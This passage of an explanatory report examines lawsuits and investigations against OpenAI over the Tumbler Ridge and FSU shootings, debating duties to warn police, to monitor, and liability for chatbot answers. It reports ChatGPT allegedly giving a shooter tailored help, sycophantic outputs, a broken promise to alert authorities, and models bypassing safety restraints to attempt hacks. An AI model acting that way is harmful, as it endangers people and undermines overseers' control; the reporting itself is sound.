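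The families are asking for damages and for court orders on bans and reporting. An order could change what OpenAI does about the next user it bans, but it would not bind other companies that run chatbots. Jay Edelson, the families' lead lawyer, told NPR that nothing in the legal system could make his clients whole, and that he hoped the trials would hold the company's leaders to account. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, argued in the same report that civil claims are a "bulwark" against reckless companies while regulation remains weak.

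Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that lawsuits or new rules will prevent such attacks. He told NPR that "what causes somebody to commit an atrocity is often not clear", and he worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. He mainly objects to the product claim, which he regards as an attempt to regulate speech. That objection applies less to the duty to warn, which concerns what OpenAI should have told the police rather than how ChatGPT answers users, but his doubt about causes applies to both.

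The two sides tried mediation during the summer, but it failed. On 2 September, thirty more people who had been at the school filed complaints in San Francisco, bringing the total there to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs include pupils, teachers and a principal. Many are suing over what they saw, which their Vancouver lawyers, Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, compared to a theatre of war. If these claims succeed, a company that fails to report a dangerous user could owe damages to everyone who was in the building.

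Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from the mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful. OpenAI did not immediately answer The Canadian Press' request for comment, so the account of a walkout is Eby's alone. Kwon wrote on social media that week that the company was approaching the litigation with respect for the families and would "continue to engage in good faith". In a statement from the B.C. government (2026), Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm, and that Altman and O'Leary had not yet acted on their commitments.

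MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reported that, on the day the thirty complaints arrived, OpenAI asked the court to send the litigation to Canada. The Gebala family had first sued there six months earlier.

The province had announced in July that it was hiring lawyers, and it filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. In the filing, the province argues, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." It says that OpenAI was negligent in not making the call. It also says that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and protective of the public, when its protections were inadequate and OpenAI did not enforce them. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that any money the province wins will support the community, including by funding a new school to replace the one where the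 shooting took place.

Sharma said the province would sue in California because OpenAI made its decision there. The province also sees the case as part of a longer campaign. In its July announcement, the B.C. government (2026) compared the planned lawsuit with its earlier ones against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies, which it brought so that the public would not have to bear the costs of corporate wrongdoing. The comparison is loose because those companies sold the product that did the damage, whereas the province's main complaint here is that OpenAI did not report a customer.

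The July announcement also referred to "explicit, flagged threats", a stronger claim than the province could have checked. Two months later Sharma said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, and that everyone should be asking why. Some of the conversations have since become public through the press, including parts of the chatbot's advice that Follman (2026) published in November in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*. Whether the June 2025 chats contained an explicit threat remains one of the most important disputed facts, because O'Leary says that reviewers found no credible and imminent planning in them.

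OpenAI responded to the province's suit with a short statement of sympathy and a promise to keep working with governments and the police. On 7 December it asked the federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

### Who made the decision

The April complaints blamed OpenAI's leadership in general for rejecting the safety team's advice. The September complaints allege that the global affairs team overruled the investigators' recommendation to tell the RCMP. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team, which handles OpenAI's public relations, public policy and political relationships.

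One of the new plaintiffs, Deidre Rushlow, teaches seventh grade at the school. Her complaint, which Bond quotes, alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes the allegation but does not know it first-hand. Lawyers often use it before they have seen the other side's documents. Lehane is not a defendant.

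Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. Company records should make this specific denial easy to test. Organisation charts, emails and case notes would show who received the recommendation and who rejected it. Kwon did not give this information in his statement to Bond.

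Who decided against calling the police, and why, matters more to blame than to duty. If a public relations executive overruled trained investigators to avoid bad headlines, a jury would probably judge OpenAI harshly. If a lawyer or senior investigator honestly thought the evidence fell short, the company would look careful but mistaken. Under the families' main argument, OpenAI should have called the RCMP in either case, because an honest mistake about the threshold left the town just as uninformed. This standard is demanding because a company would have to act on its investigators' alarm even when a manager had sincere doubts.

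There is good reason to give the investigators' view extra weight, because they had read the chats closely and had less to lose than their managers from an embarrassing referral. A rule could require a company to alert police whenever its investigators recommend it, and let managers add cases but not remove them. Such a rule would have settled the June 2025 case without anyone having to define "imminent". But it might lead managers to choose investigators who are more cautious about recommending referrals, or discourage investigators from putting recommendations in writing.

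### What the governments asked for

The province wants legislation as well as damages. Sharma went to Ottawa to see the federal ministers Solomon and Marc Miller, then sent a letter asking mainly for minimum safety standards for young people online. Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, asked for something closer to a duty to report. In a B.C. government statement (2026), he called for national rules with "clear reporting thresholds", which would apply to every AI company once someone had identified a credible risk or serious safety concern.

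Federal ministers had been less precise in February, when they demanded concrete changes from OpenAI. Canadian authorities also promised national rules requiring technology companies to report threats on their platforms. OpenAI responded that it would take further steps to meet the government's concerns, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Ottawa has since introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which Sharma welcomed in a B.C. government statement as a promising step.

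Glumac's wording ties the obligation to risks that somebody has identified. Solomon went a little further in March when he asked Altman to reconsider a year of flagged messages, because a classifier can flag a message that no employee reads closely. But he was still asking OpenAI to review material it already had, and neither man asked the company to search more widely.

### Knowing and looking

The argument from knowledge supports a duty to report but does not, by itself, support a duty to monitor. A passer-by who sees smoke should ring the fire brigade, but nobody thinks passers-by must patrol the street looking for fires. If OpenAI had never read Van Rootselaar's chats, it would have had no information to report.

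That is a problem for the part of the families' case about the second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting. If that is true, the families cannot complain that OpenAI kept quiet about what it read there, and must instead argue that it should have found her.

They can do so without asking OpenAI to search for every dangerous user. By June 2025 the company had identified one person as a problem and decided that she should not use ChatGPT. It could have made a serious effort to check that she stayed off the service, using whatever it knew about her. Unlike a duty to monitor all users, this duty arises from what the company already knew about a specific person. It would also affect far fewer people's privacy, but it would not cover Ikner, whom OpenAI had never banned.

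A broader duty to look for danger needs a different basis. It could rest on the risk a company creates. A manufacturer has to test its product for dangers even if no customer has complained, and if a chatbot can encourage a violent person or help them plan, its maker may have to check whether that is happening. The duty could also rest on the province's claim about promises, that a company that tells the public it watches for danger gives parents and police a reason to relax, so it should watch properly. OpenAI described its monitoring publicly in August 2025, two months after the ban and about six months before the attack, so the promise is more relevant to the second account than to the decision not to report the first.

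A duty to warn that applies only once a company knows of a threat also gives companies a reason not to look for threats. Suppose one chatbot maker employs fifty people to read flagged chats and keeps careful notes. In a year it finds 500 alarming users and reports 200 to police. One of the 300 it doesn't report kills somebody. A second company employs nobody to read chats, and one of its users also kills somebody. The first company's records would show the victim's lawyers when staff reviewed the killer's chats and that they disagreed about them, while the second company would have no such records. If only the first company has to pay damages, its directors may question the decision to hire reviewers.

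A company could protect itself this way and still monitor its users. It could let software ban users automatically, so that no employee judges whether they are dangerous, or tell its reviewers to record rule violations without giving an opinion about risk. Either practice would make it harder to prevent another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge and to prove a case against the company afterward.

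Companies have other reasons to monitor conversations. They want to keep criminals off their services, they fear the publicity that follows an attack, and they may be liable for what the chatbot told the attacker whether or not anyone at the company read it. Some evidence suggests that these reasons are enough. US law requires online services to report child sexual exploitation that they know about, but not to search for it, and OpenAI still sends very large numbers of these reports, which it could hardly do without searching.

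The comparison with abuse images is only partly reassuring. A service can often recognise a known abuse image by hash-matching, so staff make few difficult judgements and the company seldom has to defend a decision not to report. But a company could be sued over any violent chat that somebody reads and does not refer, so it has a stronger incentive to stop reading chats than to stop checking images.

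Courts and legislators can reduce that temptation. In many areas of law, someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it is treated as knowing it. Under such a rule, a company could not avoid a duty to warn by telling reviewers to stop reading an alarming chat halfway through, or by leaving its most serious flags unopened. A law could also treat a company as knowing about a threat whenever it bans a user for planning violence, whether a person or a program imposed the ban.

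Neither rule would affect a company that never built a detection system. Only a duty to monitor would, and every chatbot maker would then have to search the conversations of all its users, almost none of whom are planning to hurt anyone. Some supporters of the families may accept this, but it would require much more of companies than one telephone call to the RCMP.

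## The view that companies answer for what the chatbot says

A company can limit a duty to warn by not reading its users' chats, but its chatbot still responds to those users. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, considers the help ChatGPT gave the gunman to be the first wrong in the Florida State University case, whether or not anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

This approach requires less guesswork from the company. An investigator deciding whether to report Martin, the invented warehouse worker, has to predict what he will do. Judging ChatGPT's side of the conversation only requires deciding whether it should have discussed evening staffing with a man who had just mentioned a gun and his supervisor. Some guesswork remains, because the same answer would be harmless if Martin were drawing up a rota.

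### If ChatGPT were a person

On 21 April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). At a press conference, he named the charge as "principal in first-degree murder" (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, 2026).

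If someone commits or attempts a crime, Florida treats anyone who aided, abetted or counseled it as a principal, who is as guilty as the person who carried it out. For example, a driver who waits outside a bank can face the same charge as the robber inside.

To convict someone under this rule, a Florida jury has to find that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something to assist or encourage it. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is knowing that someone might commit a crime. A shop assistant who sells a crowbar to a burglar has not committed burglary, even if the customer seemed suspicious, but a jury could convict an assistant who heard the plan and picked out the best crowbar for the job.

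Uthmeier said that his prosecutors would charge a person who had answered Ikner's questions on the morning of the attack, but a conviction would be far from certain. Jurors would have to infer the person's intent from what they knew and did. Someone who read those questions in order and kept answering would struggle to persuade a jury that they meant no harm. But that person might have been distracted, or might have taken the questions for morbid curiosity, and would then have behaved badly without being an accomplice to murder.

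Florida cannot prosecute ChatGPT itself, so prosecutors would have to charge OpenAI or someone who works there. Law360 noted that corporations have been charged with crimes before, but Uthmeier acknowledged that investigating a language model for possible crimes put his office in "uncharted territory". A company is usually guilty of a crime because an employee committed it in the course of their work, at least partly for the company's benefit, and the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have read Ikner's chats before the shooting, and an employee who had never heard of him could hardly have intended to help him kill people.

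Some US courts have combined what several employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge. That approach might help prosecutors show that OpenAI as a whole understood the risk that its chatbot would advise a killer, but it would not show that the company intended to kill if none of its employees did.

Under the accomplice theory, the best evidence of a company's intent would be that an employee saw a user planning murder and let ChatGPT keep helping. The theory therefore gives companies a reason not to read chats, as a duty to warn does.

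A manslaughter charge would avoid part of this difficulty. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by culpable negligence, meaning a reckless disregard for human life, and does not require intent to kill. Prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI caused the deaths, even though another person chose to fire the gun. Uthmeier has spoken of murder in his public statements.

### Florida's case so far

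| Date in 2026 | Florida's step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Inquiry into OpenAI | Grew into the criminal investigation |
| 21 April | Criminal investigation over the FSU shooting | No reported charge |
| 1 June | Civil suit against OpenAI and Altman | Before a state court in Highlands County |
| 8 September | Proposal for new criminal penalties | Not law |
| 28 September | Request for a temporary injunction | No reported ruling |

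Jacksonville Today's *Florida’s attorney general launches probe into OpenAI* (2026) described the first inquiry as an investigation of suspected harm to minors, but Uthmeier also mentioned the shooting from the start. *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026) quoted his demand for answers about activities that had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting". Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation twelve days later, after prosecutors had reviewed Ikner's chat logs.

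The prosecutors' subpoenas cover 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, from the month of Ikner's earliest released messages to a year after the shooting. Prosecutors want all of OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, as well as its policies on cooperating with the police, including on reporting "possible past, present, or future crime". If a policy changed, OpenAI must hand over every version with the dates. Those documents would show far more about how its referral threshold developed than the few phrases it has published.

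The subpoenas also require OpenAI to supply charts of its senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on those dates. Prosecutors need these names to identify a person whose conduct they can attribute to the company.

The reporting policies that prosecutors want from OpenAI would show what kinds of danger the company expected from violent users, and its training materials might show what staff were told to ignore. These documents could be relevant to the company's liability even though ChatGPT's answers would have helped Ikner just as much whatever OpenAI told the police. Uthmeier said he would decide about corporate liability after seeing the documents.

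The Florida Attorney General's Office said in a 1 June press release on the civil suit that the criminal investigation was continuing. In late September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described it as an examination of possible charges. By early December, no charges against OpenAI or any of its staff had become public.

#### The civil suit

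Florida has an easier task in its civil suit. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Altman as defendants. It says that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted", but none of its ten counts is for aiding and abetting. Four are brought under the state's consumer protection law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

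Florida must prove much less under the consumer protection law than it would to show that a company was an accomplice to murder. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer protection law, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company could meet that test through carelessness alone, which would not be enough to make it an accomplice.

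The civil claims also concern decisions people made long before Ikner typed his questions. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, which acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. The state argues that OpenAI therefore knew for years that ChatGPT could advise criminals. It also alleges that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test a later model, GPT-4o, and that OpenAI cut months of testing to a week to launch it before a Google product.

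The allegation about testing would be damaging if true, but it is only loosely connected to FSU. The complaint lists five people who used GPT-4o, including Van Rootselaar but not Ikner.

Florida's failure-to-warn count differs from the Tumbler Ridge families' claim that OpenAI failed to warn the police about a user. Florida alleges that OpenAI did not warn its users about ChatGPT's dangers, such as addiction or unprompted suggestions of violence. Its complaint mentions the Tumbler Ridge attack in one line of a list of violent incidents and omits the June 2025 ban and the decision not to call the RCMP. It also gives the number killed as nine, apparently counting the shooter.

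The complaint addresses reporting most directly in its account of Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, and then did not alert them. Such a promise could mislead a user about whether anyone is coming to help. The state seeks damages, penalties, protections for children's data and an end to what it calls misleading claims about safety, but it does not ask the court to make OpenAI report anyone.

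PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported the state's claim that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues* quotes Uthmeier accusing the company of choosing "profit over public safety". An OpenAI spokesperson told PYMNTS that the company was "committed to getting this right" and had put protections for minors in place.

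The two sides then argued over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint cites a federal law on children's online privacy. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported that Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and asked Cannon on 10 July to send the case back. On 10 September, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that the judge had done so. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

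#### New penalties and a halt to new models

Two days earlier, Uthmeier had proposed changing the criminal law to penalize corporations when their chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) described penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes.

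The proposal suggests that Uthmeier considers the existing law on principals insufficient, though a prosecutor may also want a new statute simply to remove doubt. The new statute's effect would depend mostly on what prosecutors had to prove about the company's state of mind. A law that punished a company whenever a criminal found an answer useful would cover a chatbot that gave a robber directions to a bank. If prosecutors had to show that the company intended the crime, the new law would have the same gap as the old one. A recklessness standard, which lies between the two, would make a company guilty if it knew that its chatbot was likely to help people plan attacks and released it without reasonable precautions.

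On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the civil suit continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. The state also objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person and to features that prolong conversations.

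The motion relies heavily on incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints, including attempts to hack US government websites. Walker and Lotz (2026) noted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the motion cites their outlet's report of tens of thousands of security incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Florida argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed outside limits of this kind: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that month and resumed it on 1 October. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than one company.

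These incidents may justify stricter control of AI development, but they have little to do with what ChatGPT told Ikner. An injunction on these terms could stop OpenAI's next model without changing its practice on police referrals.

### The letter from 42 attorneys general

Florida also signed a letter that 42 attorneys general sent to 13 AI companies in December 2025, two months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The signatories came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several makers of companion chatbots. The attorneys general gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*.

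The letter is mainly about sycophantic and delusional chatbot output. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* explains that the attorneys general call an output sycophantic if it exploits a user's quirks, for example by validating doubts, fuelling anger or urging impulsive acts. They call it delusional if it is false or likely to mislead. The attorneys general told the companies that many of their chatbots' conversations might break the law, which is close to Uthmeier's view that the wrong lies in what the chatbot says.

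They asked for safety tests, procedures for recalling a dangerous product, and clear warnings about harmful outputs. They also wanted companies to adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional answers and to keep revenue decisions separate from safety decisions. None of the demands described in MediaPost or the states' own announcements would require a company to tell the police about a dangerous user.

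The letter does ask companies to promptly notify users whom a chatbot has exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional output. This is sensible for someone who has taken bad medical advice, but less obviously so for a violent person whose delusions the chatbot has encouraged. *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, lists among the cases behind the letter a 56-year-old man's murder-suicide, in which his 83-year-old mother also died. A notice might have made him doubt what he had read, but it would not have warned his mother.

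The attorneys general were thinking mostly about vulnerable users, especially children. Four of the five cases in the Connecticut announcement each involve one death, and at least two of those deaths were teenage suicides. The omission of police reports may therefore be weak evidence of what the signatories would want for a user like Van Rootselaar, whose ban was not yet public.

Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that a coalition of the same size, though perhaps not exactly the same 42 attorneys general, was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. OpenAI received a subpoena on 12 June 2026. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, reproduced *The Wall Street Journal*'s list of its subjects, which include advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, older people and sycophancy. The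 list does not mention police reporting, though its last item, "company policies", is broad enough to include it. Florida, by contrast, asked for the reporting policies by name in its criminal subpoenas.

### Facts anyone could find

OpenAI's main reply about the FSU shooting is that ChatGPT gave facts available from public sources, which is a serious argument. Gun manuals and articles about past attacks are legal. A librarian who helped Ikner find the same facts would probably not face a murder charge. If Ikner could have found everything with a search engine in a few minutes, ChatGPT may have made little difference to whether the attack happened.

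Under the law on accomplices, however, a helper is generally guilty even if the criminal would have managed without the help. A getaway driver, for example, is guilty even if the robber could have got away without him. The public availability of the facts is more useful to OpenAI as evidence about intent, since people who answer ordinary questions with ordinary facts usually mean no harm.

A better rejoinder, from Florida's complaint, is that ChatGPT offered "bespoke advice". A gun manual is the same for every reader, whereas ChatGPT could respond to the combination of Ikner's questions. Each answer might have been harmless on its own, just as a bank's delivery times might be harmless until someone asks for them after asking how to disable an alarm. A chatbot is valuable partly because it can use context, so it is reasonable to expect its maker to use that context for safety too.

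OpenAI has since moved towards this position with its October 2026 rules. The rules show that OpenAI considers a more cautious ChatGPT practical, but they are not an admission that the earlier answers were unlawful. US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements.

This rejoinder supports Florida's civil claims much more than its murder theory. It gives a court reason to think that OpenAI should have taken more care by designing ChatGPT to notice a dangerous sequence of questions, but no reason to think that anyone at the company wanted Ikner to succeed.

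A stricter standard would also affect people with good reasons to ask. Hunters ask how guns work, and students ask how newspapers report shootings. A company that risked prosecution for answering such questions, but faced no penalty for refusing, would probably have its chatbot refuse many of them. OpenAI has also raised free speech in its defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that a widow suing OpenAI over the FSU shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

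### After the chatbot refuses

If ChatGPT does what Uthmeier wants, it declines to answer when Martin asks about the evening shift and urges him to talk to someone. OpenAI has then met its duty not to assist, but Martin still has the gun and his supervisor still knows nothing.

The refusal might even make OpenAI's silence harder to defend. If ChatGPT declined because Martin seemed to be planning violence, an OpenAI system had detected the danger. The Tumbler Ridge families' argument could apply to his case from that moment, especially if a reviewer later read the chat and agreed. A company that gets better at refusing dangerous requests will also collect more evidence about which of its users are dangerous.

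A company can refuse a request on slight suspicion, but it should need much stronger evidence before reporting the user to the police. A needless refusal annoys an innocent user for a few minutes, while a needless police visit does far more harm. Many users will fall between those two levels of suspicion, and for them the company has to decide whether a person should read the refused chat.

Accomplice law sometimes connects helping with reporting. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, an accomplice can avoid liability by ending their help before the crime and giving the police a timely warning. Someone who has already helped a would-be killer may therefore need to do more than stop. OpenAI would be in a similar position if ChatGPT answered four of Martin's questions and refused the fifth, because he would still have what he learned from the first four answers.

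A law that punished companies only for helping would not create this incentive unless it included a similar rule. OpenAI could comply by having ChatGPT refuse early and telling nobody. Referring the user to police would bring the company extra work and a possible complaint from the user without reducing its liability. Florida's prosecutors have asked to see how OpenAI decides whether to report a crime, but the state has not asked a court to make the company report crimes.

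## The view that reporting should stay a company's own judgement

OpenAI accepts that it should report some users to the police, but it wants to keep deciding which ones. Others in the technology industry, and some academics, also think that a trained reviewer who can read the whole conversation will choose better than a rule written in advance.

### Why a fixed rule might work badly

A law that required a report whenever a user mentioned both a weapon and a real person would cover Martin, the invented warehouse worker, whether he was planning to shoot his supervisor or basing a crime novel on him. Lawmakers could limit the rule to users who also mention a date and a place, but novels include those too, and some attackers never mention them. A reviewer can consider context that such a rule leaves out, such as whether Martin has spent a month drafting chapters.

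In *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Star, Yahoo's chief information security officer, Sean Zadig, described how to decide whether a threat is urgent enough to report. He said this means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted before and on other platforms, and whether they appear able to carry out the threat. Zadig and others on his team have worked in law enforcement. A statute could list these factors, but someone would still have to weigh them.

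Penalties could make a legal rule work even worse. If a company had to pay $1 million each time it failed to report a user who then attacked someone, and each report cost it $100 in staff time, it would save money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking was above one in 10,000. For users just above that threshold, about 9,999 of every 10,000 reports would concern people who would not have attacked anyone. The company would pay no penalty for those mistaken reports, so beyond the $100 it would have no financial reason to avoid them.

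OpenAI's existing reports give some idea of how many a legal duty might produce. In the first half of 2026 the company sent about 700 legally required reports of child sexual exploitation a day, compared with a little over two voluntary police referrals a day in the third quarter. A law on violence would probably have a smaller effect than this comparison suggests, because abuse images are much easier to recognise than violent plans. But police would have to assess a violent chat much as OpenAI's reviewers do, and with less of the user's history. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told the *Times* that more reports might overwhelm police.

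A law could reduce defensive reporting by penalising careless reports as well as failures to report, or by protecting companies that make honest mistakes of either kind. Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a duty on AI companies to protect or warn could clarify an uncertain area of liability. This is a fair reply, because companies that cannot predict what a jury will expect may report defensively even without a statute.

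Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants chatbot makers to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may be linked to a crime. Zadig thinks this could turn companies into agents of the government, and their investigations into searches that violate the US Constitution. His warning applies most clearly to a law that makes companies search, and less clearly to one that only requires them to report what they find in searches they chose to do.

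Marple and Zadig are closer on doubtful cases. Marple thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. Zadig said a company that knows of a threat is ethically obliged to act even if the user may not have been serious, because "we're not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard". A company that followed Zadig's advice would still decide for itself whom to report, but it might report many more people than OpenAI did in 2025.

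### OpenAI's reasons for not reporting Van Rootselaar

In February 2026 O'Leary defended OpenAI's June 2025 decision to the Canadian government, partly on the ground that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She described referrals as "complex, challenging decisions" in which the company had to protect users' privacy as well as public safety.

OpenAI also said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The company told the *Globe and Mail* that a young person could suffer if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the Tumbler Ridge families' law firm.

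If a company alerts police, a teenager who typed something violent during a bad week may have to explain it to armed officers in front of their parents. The visit could make things worse for a teenager who is already suicidal or afraid of the police. Van Rootselaar was 17 or 18 when OpenAI reviewed her chats, so the concern about young users was relevant to her case.

But a referral does not have to lead to an unannounced visit. The RCMP could have checked its records, telephoned a parent or decided to do nothing. Local police had dealt with Van Rootselaar before, which OpenAI's reviewers probably did not know. The risk of distress is a better reason for police to choose their response carefully than for OpenAI to withhold the information. Still, OpenAI cannot control what officers do with a referral, so it has to consider that they may handle it badly.

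OpenAI evidently thinks the risk of distressing a teenager is justified when the danger is suicide. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. He published this three months after OpenAI decided not to report Van Rootselaar. The two policies do not contradict each other, because both reserve contacting the authorities for imminent harm.

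The company no longer defends the outcome of its 2025 decision, but it still defends its right to make such decisions.

### Support from outside the industry

Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa professor who specialises in internet law and privacy, is the clearest defender of OpenAI's approach outside the industry. He told BetaKit in February that its process and high threshold for reporting sounded "quite reasonable". In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) acknowledged that a report would have been better in hindsight, but argued that people should judge the company by its processes and whether it followed them.

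That standard is fairer to OpenAI than judging it by the shooting, which its reviewers could not foresee with certainty. But Geist had not seen the chats, and he spoke months before Mother Jones reported that the chats included scenarios set in a real shopping mall. Outsiders also can't apply his standard unless they know what the company's process was. Geist complained that they didn't know, and said a minister should not have to summon executives to find out.

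Geist worries most about lower reporting thresholds and how far they would spread beyond chatbots. Most of what people write now passes through a company's computers, and he sees little difference between making OpenAI report chats and making Google monitor and report emails. He supports leaving the decision to companies, but would accept uniform national requirements if their published standards turned out to be too strict.

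Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that policy made in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one and may create new harms. Much of what people type into ChatGPT could suggest some risk, he said, and police lack the expertise to evaluate a lot of it, including messages from people with mental health problems. OpenAI's reviewers could have the same difficulty, but the company, unlike a small police force, can hire mental health specialists to advise on every hard case.

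Researchers at New York University's Center on Tech Policy have proposed a compromise, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*. After human review, companies would refer threats of serious violence that were credible, specific and imminent. They would keep their discretion over material that was concerning but not clearly illegal. The researchers suggest that 988, the US mental health crisis line, could support some users in crisis and spare them a police visit.

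Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats would probably have fallen into the discretionary category, since nobody has reported that she gave a date. The compromise would therefore still have left the company to decide whether to alert police.

Leaders in threat assessment, the work of judging how likely a particular person is to commit violence, told Mother Jones that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use does for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts towards action. They described cases in which someone intervened before any violence occurred. Their experience supports sharing information early, before a reviewer can be sure that an attack is imminent, though they did not ask for a fixed legal threshold for reporting.

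### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025, the month OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, Altman wrote on X that society might need "something like 'AI privilege'", and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations out of court, so that clients, for example, can tell their lawyers the truth without creating evidence against themselves.

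White (2025), in *The “AI Privilege” Delusion*, objected to AI privilege because chatbots are code running in data centres, not beings. But a privilege exists mainly for the person seeking help, who may need to speak freely whether a human or a machine replies. Altman made this argument in his September 2025 post, writing that people tell chatbots increasingly personal things, so those conversations need the same protection as other privileged ones, and that OpenAI was asking policymakers to provide it. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* described the aim as not having to hand compromising user data to courts.

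Altman made an exception for serious danger. Automated systems would still monitor chats, and OpenAI might escalate the most critical risks, including "threats to someone's life" and "plans to harm others", for human review. He did not mention the police in that passage, although OpenAI had announced three weeks earlier that it might refer urgent cases to them.

The privilege and the exception can coexist because a privilege limits what a court can demand, whereas in a referral the company volunteers information to prevent harm. Therapists already work under both kinds of rule. According to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that their confidentiality does not necessarily cover pending harm.

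The comparison with doctors and lawyers is less helpful to OpenAI in other respects. A doctor learns of a threat because a patient mentions it, but OpenAI finds threats by running software over users' conversations, including those of people who have never threatened anyone. Laws and professional bodies also set many of the limits on a doctor's confidentiality, and a doctor who ignores them can lose their licence. Altman asked for the protection these professions have without proposing a similar outside authority over OpenAI. The Gebala family's lawyers have used the same comparison against OpenAI, arguing that a company whose chatbot acts as a therapist has a therapist's duty to warn.

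A broad privilege could also hide OpenAI's mistakes. The chats its reviewers read are the best evidence of whether they made a reasonable decision. If a court could not obtain those chats, the company's account of them would be hard to test. A narrower law could protect users from having their chats used against them while letting a court examine how the company handled a threat.

### A company judging its own case

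Solomon replied to OpenAI in February that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The company that decides whether a user is dangerous enough to report also gains or loses from the decision.

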